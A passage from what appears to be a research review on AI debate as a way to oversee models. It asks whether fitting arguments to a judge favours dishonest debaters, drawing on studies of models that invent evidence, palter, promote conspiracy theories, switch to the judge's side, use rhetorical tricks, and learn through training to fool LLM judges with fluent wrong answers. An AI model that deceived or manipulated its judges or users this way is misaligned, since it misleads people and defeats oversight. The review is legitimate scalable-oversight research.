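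The first result converts directly into log-odds, the unit of the simple model of debate described earlier. The natural logarithm of 1.49 is 0.40, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.82. Converting the second requires an assumption about how widely opinions vary. If their standard deviation is 25 points on the 100-point scale, then 0.43 points is 0.017 standard deviations. Multiplying by 1.81, a standard conversion factor, gives about 0.03 in log-odds, or a 3% increase in the odds. This is within Salvi and colleagues' confidence interval, so the two results may not conflict.

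These estimates have very different consequences for a debate. With the illustrative values used earlier, judges are right 69% of the time when neither side tailors. If only the dishonest debater tailors and gains 0.03, accuracy falls to 68%. If it gains 0.40, accuracy falls to 60%, and at the top of Salvi and colleagues' interval it falls to 51%, barely better than guessing. The British estimate deserves much more weight because it comes from far more people and has a much narrower interval. It suggests that giving a debater a profile of the judge would change fewer than one verdict in a hundred, even if the honest side gained nothing.

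Neither number comes from a judge who heard two opposing debaters. In the British experiments nobody argued back, and in Salvi and colleagues' debates the only opponent was the person whose opinion the researchers were measuring. Both setups are closer to consultancy than to debate. An opponent might reduce the effect of a tailored appeal by exposing it, but might also leave the judge so nearly undecided that even a small effect decides the verdict.

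The British estimate also averages over people who heard welcome positions and people who heard unwelcome ones, so personalization could help with one kind and hurt with the other without this showing in the average. The positions were policy opinions with no correct answer. Anyone who uses these estimates in a debate calculation has to use the same number for the honest and the dishonest debater, which assumes the differential gain is zero.

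## Whether a false answer is easier to fit to a judge than a true one

The pessimist's argument relies on the dishonest debater's freedom to invent facts that suit the judge. Several experiments have examined what false claims add to persuasion, and in a few, the same model argued for both truths and falsehoods.

### Persuasive models and false claims

Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to check 466,769 claims that language models made in their British experiments. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. However, the changes that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, was most persuasive when told to argue with facts and evidence, but only 62% of its claims were then accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.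 With the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

The false claims may have been a by-product of making many claims rather than the reason people changed their minds. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than ten otherwise, so it may have run out of good ones. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama 3.1 405B, an open model, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. Across all the experiments, false claims added nothing to persuasion beyond what the total number of claims predicted.

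This is fairly weak evidence against the pessimist. The instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The models were also arguing about policy, where either side can usually make an accurate case, while a debater defending a false answer may need to invent more.

Invented evidence might also work better when it suits the reader. In *Tailored Truths*, Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025) had 33 people debate topics such as space tourism and online moderation with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. In some debates the model had information about the person's background and personality, and in others it could make up statistics. The most elaborate version combined the two, with one copy of the model working out what might appeal to the person, another inventing statistics to match, and a final copy writing the reply.

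| Version of the model | Debates in which the person moved towards the model's side |
|---|---|
| No special instructions | 42.7% |
| Personal information | 34.0% |
| Invented statistics | 43.5% |
| Personal information and invented statistics | 51.0% |

The version that combined personal information with invented statistics did best, as the pessimist would predict. Without personal information, the invented statistics sometimes didn't suit the listener. In one debate, the model told a supporter of climate regulation how much the rules would cost companies. But each percentage has a margin of error of about 17 points, so the differences could easily be due to chance. The combined version was also the only one that planned its replies in a private discussion, and no version combined personal information with real statistics.

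### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, compared arguments for false and true answers much more directly. In four experiments with 3,996 Americans, each person described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, and randomly assigned a language model to argue for or against the theory. A fact-checking model classed 91% of the theories as false, so the model arguing for a theory was usually defending the false answer.

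Whichever side it took, the model saw what the person had written about the theory and could respond to their particular reasons. In three of the experiments, the researchers let the model invent evidence on either side. In the other, they told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The table shows the results for the three experiments that used GPT-4o.

| Version of GPT-4o | Shift towards the theory when arguing for it | Shift away from the theory when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it | False claims when arguing against it |
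|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed, free to invent | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard, free to invent | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, truthful arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When the model could invent evidence, it was about equally persuasive for truth and for falsehood. The fourth experiment produced a similar result with newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 moved people by an average of 20.1 points when arguing for a theory and 20.3 when arguing against one. GPT-5.2, also tested, mostly declined to promote the theories.

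Arguing against a theory was more likely to produce a very large change of mind. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. This may not help an honest debater much, because a judge only has to choose between two answers, and a small shift can be enough to decide the verdict for someone who starts near 50.

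The last two rows of the table show that having to be truthful set the false side back about seven points and the true side about two, and the smaller loss could be due to chance. The pessimist is therefore right that freedom to invent helps a liar more. But it only let the false side catch up with the true side, which had a clear advantage when neither could make things up. The researchers recruited the groups separately and did not register this comparison in advance, though the false side's loss is too large to dismiss.

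Part of the loss occurred because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations in which it was supposed to do so truthfully. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory while listing accurate facts. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about a third less persuasive than the standard model, which could invent evidence.

The models that made false claims most often were also not the most persuasive. When arguing for conspiracy theories, Gemini 3 Pro made false claims 89% of the time and moved people 16 points, while Claude Opus 4.6 made them 41% of the time and moved people 23 points. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that more fabrication does not mean more persuasion, but the comparison is only suggestive because the models differ in many other ways.

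### What checking the evidence can prevent

Debate researchers can limit made-up evidence by checking quotations. In Khan, Hughes and colleagues' debates about science-fiction stories, for instance, software marked which quotations really appeared in the story. A judge can then ignore a made-up passage, however flattering.

Checking is less useful against paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues looked at the quarter of conversations in each GPT-4o experiment with the most accurate claims. When standard GPT-4o argued for a theory in these conversations, belief still rose by 11.5 points, almost as much as in its conversations overall. A model can mislead with true statements by picking out suspicious details and leaving out the ordinary explanation. In the debate about cloth masks, the dishonest debater could truthfully tell a self-reliant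 judge that officials changed their advice on masks during the pandemic. The judge may welcome this point even though it is no evidence that cloth filters as well as surgical fabric.

Checking would therefore remove only part of the dishonest debater's advantage. The debater could still choose whichever misleading truths suited the judge, though some false answers have few such truths to support them.

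An opponent can supply the missing context, and corrections in these experiments were very effective. One participant was 49% sure that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, this rose to 99%. A second conversation, in which another copy of the model rebutted the false claims, lowered it to 10%. On average in the first experiment, the correction lowered belief by 19.2 points and left people less convinced than at the start. In the fourth experiment, people whom the model had argued out of a theory also had the corrective conversation and largely stayed persuaded, so corrections seem to undo false persuasion without undoing true persuasion.

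However, this task was much easier than a debate opponent's. The researchers first warned people that the AI might have used false information. They also showed the correcting model the persuader's secret instructions, and nobody argued back. A debater who accuses its opponent of lying has to convince a judge who may hear the same accusation from the other side.

People also liked the model better when it misled them. In the first experiment, they rated its arguments 4.1 out of 5 for strength when it argued for their theory and 3.8 when it argued against it. They also found the model more informative and less adversarial when it argued for the theory. Costello and colleagues suggest that people had chosen theories they found partly credible, so a model that agreed with them seemed to be on their side. In a debate, the same effect could help whichever debater defends the answer the judge prefers,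 whether that answer is true or false.

### A quiz with right and wrong answers

Conspiracy theories are unusual falsehoods because their supporters have spent years assembling arguments for them. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used ordinary quiz questions with two possible answers each and paid participants for correct answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for the correct answer to some questions and the incorrect answer to others, without any information about the participant it was trying to persuade.

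People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. This rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. The fall was larger in percentage points, but the two shifts were similar in log-odds, at about 0.69 towards the truth and 0.65 away from it. In a second experiment with some different questions, DeepSeek v3 shifted people's log-odds by 0.51 towards the truth and 0.80 away from it. So without tailoring, a persuader arguing for a false answer can be about as effective as one arguing for a true answer, or somewhat more so.

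Over a ten-question quiz, people became less likely to follow Claude's wrong advice, by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their trust in its right advice did not clearly decline. People who noticed that Claude was arguing for a wrong answer, and stayed at least 80% confident in the right one, then followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. A judge who catches a debater lying may discount what it says later, even when it is telling the truth. A judge who sees many debates in training could learn this caution, but would need a way to find out which debaters had lied.

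### When the truth is unwelcome

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues studied people who were undecided about the theories they discussed with the models. Participants' politics and religion did not reliably predict how far the models could shift their beliefs, perhaps because few of them had much at stake. The pessimist's case depends on people with stronger attachments, whom an honest debater may be unable to persuade.

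Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who already believed a conspiracy theory. Each person explained the theory and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo used this to argue against the theory over three rounds. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in a control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. The effect in the first experiment had not faded two months later.

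The conversations also reduced belief in politically charged theories, by 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 presidential election and by 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. Among people who said their theory was extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only 5.8 points, and the true effect for this group could be close to zero. Strong attachment to a theory seems to make true arguments against it less persuasive, but not ineffective.

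*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* reports an experiment with 789 people in the days after the July 2024 assassination attempt on Donald Trump. Some Democrats thought the attack was faked, and some Republicans thought it was an inside job, so the theories suited the loyalties of the people who held them. A conversation with a language model reduced belief by 0.38 standard deviations compared with control groups that read a fact sheet or discussed something else with the model.

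These results are encouraging for an honest debater who knows the judge. However, the models persuaded people by finding out why they believed something and answering those reasons, not by knowing their values. *Just the facts*, an experiment with 1,297 people, varied how GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories. GPT-4 still succeeded when it gave people information without otherwise trying to persuade them, and failed only when it was told to persuade them without presenting any counterevidence. In the 2024 study, a professional fact-checker examined 128 of GPT-4 Turbo's claims and rated 127 true, so the model evidently did not need to lie.

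But every model in these experiments was arguing for what the researchers took to be the truth. We don't know how much further the same believers would have moved towards a false claim that flattered them. The closest thing to a test happened by accident in the 2024 study, where 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that really happened, such as MK Ultra, the CIA's programme of mind-control experiments. The model did not reduce their belief, and the difference from its effect on false theories was statistically significant. This is only weak evidence that people are harder to argue out of true beliefs than false ones, because it rests on very few participants.

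### Models that choose the judge's side

A debater that can choose its answer can argue for whatever the judge already thinks. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether four models would do this: OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash.

The researchers began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore a struggling student's cheating. They put each question to each model five times, then reworded it to see whether the answer stayed the same. After discarding questions on which any model was inconsistent, they had 145 left. For each, they wrote a description of a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above retribution would face a vindictive judge who approved of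 vigilantes.

The models then chose which side to defend before this judge. All four often defended the judge's view instead of their own, but rarely switched sides without a description of the judge. Claude and Gemini switched more often in consultancy, where they would have no opponent, while the two OpenAI models switched more often in debate.

Switching to argue against their own view did not seem to help the models win. In debates of three turns each, with both sides writing at once, every model had a higher Elo rating when arguing for its own view than against it. Carro and colleagues say this supports the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

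The experiment can't show that tailoring fails, however, because the judge did not have the personality that the debaters had read about. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective. A judge who really was vindictive might have rewarded the switch.

How well the models argued may also explain little of their advantage when defending their own views. When the judge ruled repeatedly on the same question in these debates, it chose the same side about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating, and Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs were responsible. If language models tend to share moral views, a debater arguing for its own view would usually be arguing for the judge's view as well. When GPT-5 compared arguments by the same model, it rated those against the model's own view as clearer, more relevant and better supported, so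 the models apparently lost despite writing good arguments for positions they rejected.

Because the questions were matters of opinion, the results also say nothing directly about whether truth or falsehood is easier to defend.

### Reluctance to use borrowed values

Human advocates sometimes refuse to tailor even when they think it would work. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024) asked 249 American liberals to choose between a message that appealed to conservative values and one that appealed to liberal values, with the goal of persuading conservatives to be more pro-environmental. Most (73%) chose the conservative message, mainly because they thought it would be effective. Those who rejected it said they needed to feel true to their own beliefs and values. Overall, participants felt the liberal message had more integrity, whichever one they had chosen.

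Such reluctance could put honest debaters at a disadvantage. Someone willing to lie about masks probably won't hesitate to praise self-reliance insincerely, while a scrupulous opponent might argue only from their own values and lose.

It is unclear whether training a model to be honest would make it hold back in the same way. Such training can make a model reluctant to defend falsehoods. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it complied in only 21% of conversations and argued against the theory in 62%. But this reluctance weakens only the dishonest debater, and it would make a debate hard to run, since one side has to argue for the false answer.

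The models in Carro and colleagues' experiment showed little sign of reluctance to appeal to values they didn't share when they switched to the judge's side. Still, training a model never to mislead people could also make it avoid reframing arguments, if it learned to treat any insincere appeal as a kind of lie. Researchers could test this by giving models the choice that Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla gave people.

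### Can an honest debater tailor its arguments?

Presenting a truth in terms of someone else's values isn't necessarily dishonest. A doctor who dislikes golf can truthfully tell a golfer that an operation will improve their swing. The doctor doesn't claim to enjoy golf, and the patient gets a good reason to have the operation. Similarly, an honest debater can tell a self-reliant judge to look at the mask material rather than take an agency's word for it, whatever the debater thinks of self-reliance.

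A language model would be lying if it said that it grew up in the judge's town or makes its own masks. A debater would also be dishonest if it told the judge that health agencies are corrupt without any reason to think so. An honest debater can only work around a judge's distrust, while a dishonest one can also encourage it. This may put the honest debater at a disadvantage, since people in the HPV vaccine experiment paid close attention to whether an expert seemed to share their values.

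Appeals to values are harder to defend when the question is purely factual. Self-reliance may be a good reason to find out which masks work, but it is not evidence of whether cloth masks do. A debater who used disgust at pollution to strengthen a judge's belief in climate change, as Feinberg and Willer's article did, might say nothing false, but the judge would believe the truth for a bad reason.

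A useful test is whether an argument would still persuade the judge if the judge knew why the debater chose it. The advice to examine the material would probably pass, because the judge can follow it and check the result. An appeal to disgust to get the judge to accept temperature records probably would not. A debater that used only arguments that pass could still choose its examples, sources and order of points to suit the judge, but it would have to give up some of the tricks a liar can use.

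### A comparison that nobody seems to have made

None of these experiments compares how much tailoring helps a true answer with how much it helps a false one to the same question. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues came closest, but their models always saw the person's reasons, so the results don't show how much seeing them helped either side.

Researchers could extend their design by withholding those reasons from the model in half of the conversations and adding a profile of the person's values and loyalties in the other half.

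If responses vary as much as they did in the first conspiracy experiment, a study would need roughly 1,500 people in each of its four groups to detect a three-point difference between the two sides' gains from tailoring on the 100-point belief scale. That is about 6,000 people for questions where the truth is welcome and another 6,000 for questions where it isn't. If tailoring adds as little as it did in the British experiments, the difference could easily be too small to detect even with this many people.

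## What debates before judges with strong beliefs have shown

Three groups of researchers have studied how judges decide when two AI systems contradict each other. Rahman and colleagues recruited judges with opposing views about COVID-19, Carro and colleagues compared judges who began with true and false beliefs about science, and Liu and colleagues gave one debater a rhetorical trick. Only Rahman and colleagues told the debaters who the judge was, and only when a language model played the judge.

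### Believers and sceptics judge the same claims

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 Americans online and chose 68 of them as judges. Half held mainstream views about the pandemic. The other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The judges assessed claims from a pool of 121 that experts had checked against scientific articles. They could not open the sources that the AI systems cited, so they had to rely on the arguments alone. They completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies, and the table shows how often they were right before and after hearing the arguments.

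| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both groups about seven points more accurate. A lone consultant made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics somewhat more accurate. After the researchers allowed for each person judging several claims, the difference between the groups could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.13), so it is only weak evidence that mainstream judges need an opponent more than sceptics do.

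The comparison with consultancy also slightly favors debate. The judges did the consultancies first, and the researchers then picked 51 of the 68 to judge debates because they had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. By then, those judges also had some practice. However, they were only about two points more accurate before the debates than the full group had been before the consultancies, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole ten-point difference in final accuracy.

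All these judges had strong views about the pandemic, but it is less clear that their loyalties affected their verdicts. Before the debates, the sceptics were only two points less accurate than the mainstream judges. Many of the claims have little to do with politics, such as whether men often have more antibodies than women after exposure, or whether flight helped bats evolve protection against viruses. Others are more political, such as whether hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, consistently helps hospital patients with COVID-19. Rahman and colleagues report results by the judge's group but not by whether the true answer suited that group, so errors on both kinds of claim are counted together.

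### What the opponent's reply changes

The average accuracy figures hide a good deal of switching, both from wrong answers to right ones and from right to wrong. The next table shows how often judges changed their answer, depending on whether their first answer was right and on what they then heard. Rahman and colleagues report the consultancy figures directly. The debate figures are calculated from the accuracy before and after debate and the share of judges who switched.

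| First answer | What the judge heard | All who switched | Mainstream | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Consultant for the true answer | 74.7% | 77.5% | 72.1% |
| Wrong | Debate | 44.8% | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| Wrong | Consultant for the false answer | 18.9% | 9.3% | 27.7% |
| Right | Consultant for the false answer | 50.7% | 60.5% | 39.1% |
| Right | Debate | 15.2% | 13.4% | 17.2% |
| Right | Consultant for the true answer | 10.4% | 8.8% | 11.9% |

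A consultant who disagreed with the judge was more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing against it, by 33 points among sceptics and 17 among mainstream judges. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead, perhaps because people who trust official science are also more willing to trust an articulate AI that cites sources, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

Adding an honest opponent seems to have removed most of the false case's effect. Among judges who began with the right answer, 50.7% abandoned it after hearing only the false case, compared with 15.2% after hearing both sides. The latter is not much higher than the 10.4% who switched even when the consultant agreed with them.

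The dishonest debater's reply also worked, reducing the share of mistaken judges who came to accept the truth from 74.7% to 44.8%. In log-odds, the honest reply had an effect of about 1.75 and the dishonest reply about 1.29. The honest debater again seems to have the advantage, but with this number of sessions the difference could be due to chance.

Debate did better than consultancy because it misled fewer of the judges who began with the right answer, 15% compared with 31%. Debate corrected 45% of mistaken judges, about the same as the 46% that consultants corrected, averaged over consultants arguing for true and false answers.

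Rahman and colleagues found much the same pattern when they used language models to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges became more accurate when a consultant was right and much less accurate when it was wrong, while debate changed their accuracy less. The climate results are weak evidence, because about 80% of the climate claims were true and a judge could have scored well by believing every claim.

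An opponent might have prevented the judge's error in one of the human consultancies. A sceptical judge was 75% confident in the true claim that air conditioning had carried droplets containing the virus. The consultant argued that this was false, mentioning a study of a restaurant in Guangzhou where air conditioning might have spread the droplets but blaming the direction of the airflow instead. The judge asked whether air conditioners recirculate air, but the consultant returned to poor ventilation. The judge welcomed this, remarked that people had exaggerated the spread of COVID, and ended up 100% confident in the false answer.

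The consultant knew nothing about this judge's beliefs, and its false answer happened to be one that a sceptic would like. An opponent could have pointed out that the airflow in the restaurant came from the air conditioner, but it is less clear whether the judge would have wanted to listen.

### Judges who are confidently wrong

A judge's confidence partly predicts how hard they are to correct. In the COVID-19 study, debate corrected 61.5% of judges who began with the wrong answer and at most 40% confidence in it, but 33.3% of those who began at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected 41.9% of judges who were this confident, even though the consultant argued for the false answer in many sessions. The difference between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, but these results don't suggest that an opponent helps with the judges who are hardest to persuade.

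Carro and colleagues also found that debate can correct people's mistaken beliefs, but few people would defend the beliefs they tested for long. They first asked participants a general question, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and then a related one, such as whether the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or had only funded exploratory research. Each participant then read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered the related question again. The main result for debate comes from 92 of the 507 participants, since many of the others judged in panels or under other conditions.

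Among people who read a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 participants in consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate readers were much more likely to correct a mistake than to make a new one. Of the 54 who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right answer gave it up.

Debate raised accuracy more among participants with a false general belief (from 20.0% to 44.4%) than among those with a true one (from 61.7% to 70.2%), although neither change is statistically significant by itself. After the debate, the first group still did worse than chance. With so few participants, even the overall accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance.

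The researchers chose subjects on which people have weak opinions, such as exoplanets, quantum computers and supersonic aircraft. They avoided politically divisive subjects, which often have no clear right answer. Before the debate, participants' average confidence was only 58 out of 100. Changing your mind about subjects like these carries little social risk, so the experiment mainly tested whether debate can correct ignorance.

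To study stronger beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to judge as someone who held either the true or the false general belief about each subject. In some experiments they then asked it about the claim the debaters had just discussed, and in others about a different claim on the same subject. The table shows its accuracy before and after the debate.

| Assigned belief | Debate, same claim | Debate, different claim | Consultancy |
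|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% to 93.4% | 88.9% to 96.5% | 92% to 75% |
| False | 13.1% to 8.1% | 14.6% to 5.6% | 11% to 21% |

After hearing both sides, judges with false beliefs became less accurate and those with true beliefs became more accurate. Both changes were statistically significant for the different claim but could be due to chance for the same claim. A consultant had the opposite effect, moving both groups towards the middle.

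The debaters did not know the judge's beliefs, so tailoring cannot explain this. More likely, every debate included an argument for what the judge already believed, and the judge accepted it. People responded similarly in the HPV vaccine experiment, where unattributed arguments on both sides widened the gap between groups.

Other models behaved differently. Among judges with false beliefs, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered GPT-5.2's from 16.7% to 5.6%. Each model had instructions to answer authentically from its assigned belief, but also to revise that belief if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. The results may therefore mostly show how each model balanced these conflicting instructions.

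### When both debaters know who the judge is

The persona test by Rahman and colleagues comes closest to measuring tailoring in a debate. In it, GPT-4o judged the claims while playing people from the human study. Accuracy was 78.5% when both debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when neither did. They do not report a statistical test of this difference. If each figure comes from about 448 verdicts, as in the human debates, the margin of error on the 1.2-point difference is about five points either way.

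This is mildly reassuring, because accuracy should have fallen if tailoring had given dishonest debaters a large advantage over honest ones across all these debates. In the simple additive model described earlier, the increase of 1.2 points would mean that the honest debater gained about 0.07 more in log-odds than the dishonest one. The differential gain would then be slightly negative, with a margin of error of about 0.3.

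But the gains may not be additive. If a profile of the judge also helps an honest debater expose its opponent's appeals, accuracy might hardly change when both debaters have the profile, yet still fall when only the dishonest one has it. To detect this, an experiment would have to give the profile to one side at a time.

The average could also hide changes in opposite directions, because Rahman and colleagues do not break the result down by the persona's beliefs or by whether the true answer fit those beliefs. The two-point average drop in the earlier illustration would be too small to notice in this test.

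The persona was not the only difference between the two conditions. The instructions that described the judge also limited each highlighted piece of evidence to a few words and warned debaters that they would lose points for repeating it. Changes like these could shift accuracy by a percentage point on their own. Both sets of instructions said that "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty", so the debater with the true answer was as free to mislead as its opponent.

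GPT-4o also probably lacked the loyalties of the people it was imitating. Without a persona, it judged 69.8% of debates correctly, so playing people with strong and often mistaken beliefs seems to have made it more accurate. The persona didn't make it judge more like the real person either. In debates, it agreed with the human judges' verdicts 66.1% of the time with their personas and 67.9% without. For sceptical judges, agreement was 64.8% with the persona and 70.4% without. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated.

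The persona improved agreement in consultancy from 52.2% to 64.7%, so it had some effect on the model, but that effect may have been much weaker than a real sceptic's convictions. The Claude Sonnet 4 judges with assigned false beliefs had the opposite problem. They began with only 13% of answers right and seemed almost impossible to persuade. A simulated judge's stubbornness depends heavily on how the researchers write its instructions, and neither set of instructions clearly reproduces a person with a personal stake in the question.

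Rahman and colleagues suggest a version with human judges as future work. This would be a modest extension of their study, because they already have the judges' survey answers, which they used to write the personas.

### A trick the opponent could not answer

In the detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues, each side opened by setting out the facts, then made an accusation and a rebuttal. Neither side could invent evidence. One side used a rhetorical trick in its accusation and rebuttal, which was one of four kinds: unnecessary jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or repeated appeals to the facts it had presented first, to make the judge anchor on them.

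The 8.6-point shift towards the side using a trick has a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. Estimates for individual tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any single trick.

The researchers showed each rewritten debate to six language models and kept it only if at least one model switched its verdict to the side the trick favoured and none switched away. They regenerated the rest. Because of this selection, an ordinary attempt at manipulation would probably have a smaller effect. But a debater trained to win will also keep whatever works on its judges, so the selected tricks may reasonably approximate what training would produce.

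The tricks were also the same for every judge, and the judges had no reason to care whether a schoolboy or his mother was responsible for the boy's disappearance.

The published counts allow a rough comparison between the honest and dishonest sides. The side accusing the real culprit won 51% of verdicts without tricks and about 60% with one. The side accusing an innocent suspect won 49% without a trick and about 57% with one. Both sides therefore gained between eight and nine points, but the margin of error on the difference between their gains is about 26 points because only 72 people judged the original debates. The result is consistent with tricks helping both sides equally and also with tricks helping liars far more.

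These debates were also almost evenly balanced before anyone added a trick, which is where a small push changes the most verdicts.

Judges who correctly identified the manipulated side were less likely to have voted for it (48%, compared with 63% of the others). But the researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so some judges may have decided that a suspect was innocent and then called the accuser biased, in which case noticing the manipulation did not protect them. In the original debates, where the researchers had added no bias, 49% of judges still reported it.

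Noticing the trick also did not help judges find the culprit. Those who identified the side using it were right 52% of the time, and the others 51%. The researchers gave the trick to the truthful side about as often as to the other, so a judge who voted against whoever seemed manipulative would reject a true accusation about as often as a false one. Voting that way would improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters manipulate more than honest ones, or if their tricks are easier to spot.

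Paying attention to facts offered judges no clear protection either. Those who based their verdict on physical evidence were more accurate overall, but they still sided with the debater using the trick 69% of the time, although only 45 of the judges who saw a trick explained their verdict this way.

The opponent's speeches were unchanged from the original debate, so the 8.6 points measure the effect of the trick when the opponent does not respond to it, though the judge still hears the opponent's case.

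### Can a reply undo an appeal to identity?

The COVID-19 debates give the best evidence that replies work, but mostly against false or misleading claims of fact. Rahman and colleagues had two language models classify the persuasive strategies in the arguments that human judges read. The most common strategy, presenting conflicting evidence, appeared in about two thirds of debates. Debaters rarely tried to build rapport with the judge, tell stories or appeal to psychological needs. They had no information about the judge and were told to use a scholarly tone. An honest opponent could therefore help a great deal just by correcting factual claims.

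An appeal to identity gives the opponent less to correct. If a debater says that people in the judge's town have always looked after themselves, the opponent may have no reason to deny it. The opponent can object that this has nothing to do with how well cloth filters a virus, but doing so uses part of a short turn to criticise something the judge enjoyed hearing. The detective-story debates suggest that presentation can sway a judge who hears both sides argue from the same facts, but they don't show how much of that effect would remain if the opponent objected to it.

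Replies from an opponent also seem to keep judges close to their initial answers. In the COVID-19 study, adding an opponent made people less likely to abandon an answer, right or wrong. Debate corrected only a third of the confident judges who were wrong. The Claude Sonnet 4 judges moved further towards their assigned beliefs after a debate, whether those beliefs were true or false. Sniderman and Theriault's respondents fell back on their existing principles when they heard competing frames. The resemblance may be partly coincidence, because these studies differ in almost every other respect and the language-model results varied between models.

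If replies work this way, they would protect the judge's accuracy when the truth already suits the judge and make an honest debater less likely to win when it doesn't. A dishonest debater whose answer fits the judge's loyalties might only have to keep the judge from changing sides, and a familiar objection or a reminder of past official mistakes might be enough.

The honest debater has the harder job in these debates, because it must overcome the judge's reluctance while its opponent encourages that reluctance. Moral reframing would be most useful here, but none of the three studies tried it on a person. In the debate about cloth masks, a study could test whether a self-reliant judge who accepts the advice to look at the material still accepts it after the opponent praises the judge's sewing.

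## Whether training teaches debaters to tailor, and what limits it

In most of the experiments so far, models tailored their arguments because researchers told them to. A developer who trains debaters by rewarding wins could get the same behaviour without asking for it. During training, a system argues many debates, and each update makes it more likely to use the kinds of argument that won. If judges tend to side with whoever appeals to self-reliance, the system will make that appeal more often, whether or not it understands why the appeal works.

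### Learning one judge's quirks or learning to read any judge

Suppose 70% of the judges in a pool value self-reliance. Appealing to it raises a debater's chance of winning by 10 percentage points with those judges and lowers it by 10 with the rest. A debater that always makes the appeal gains 4 points on average (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10), so training would teach it to do so even if it learned nothing about individual judges. A debater that could tell the judges apart, and made the appeal only to those who value self-reliance, would gain 7 points. Training therefore also rewards noticing clues about the judge. For example, a judge who asks who paid for a study is probably suspicious of institutions, and a record of the judge's past verdicts would reveal more.

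If a debater has only learned a habit of arguing one way, developers can remove its advantage by bringing in judges with different tastes, but a debater that has learned to work out what each judge prefers would adapt to the new judges too.

There is good evidence that models trained against a particular judge learn to exploit its weaknesses. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small language models on school mathematics, rewarding them when a judge accepted their solutions. The judges were also language models and stayed fixed during training. One judge accepted 57% of the smallest model's answers before training and 91% after, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong solutions were often fluent. A stronger judge accepted one that was correct until its last line, which gave the sum of 5, 8 and 28 as 31.

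How far the models could fool a judge depended heavily on the judge. Across similarly sized judges from three model families, training the models moved the judge between 37% and 85% of the way to accepting every wrong answer. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem when models train on their own verdicts. Exploiting a judge may not require training, since *Debate with self play best of n optimization* reports that choosing the best of several attempts is sometimes enough. These results concern judges' errors in general, and none involved a judge's values or loyalties.

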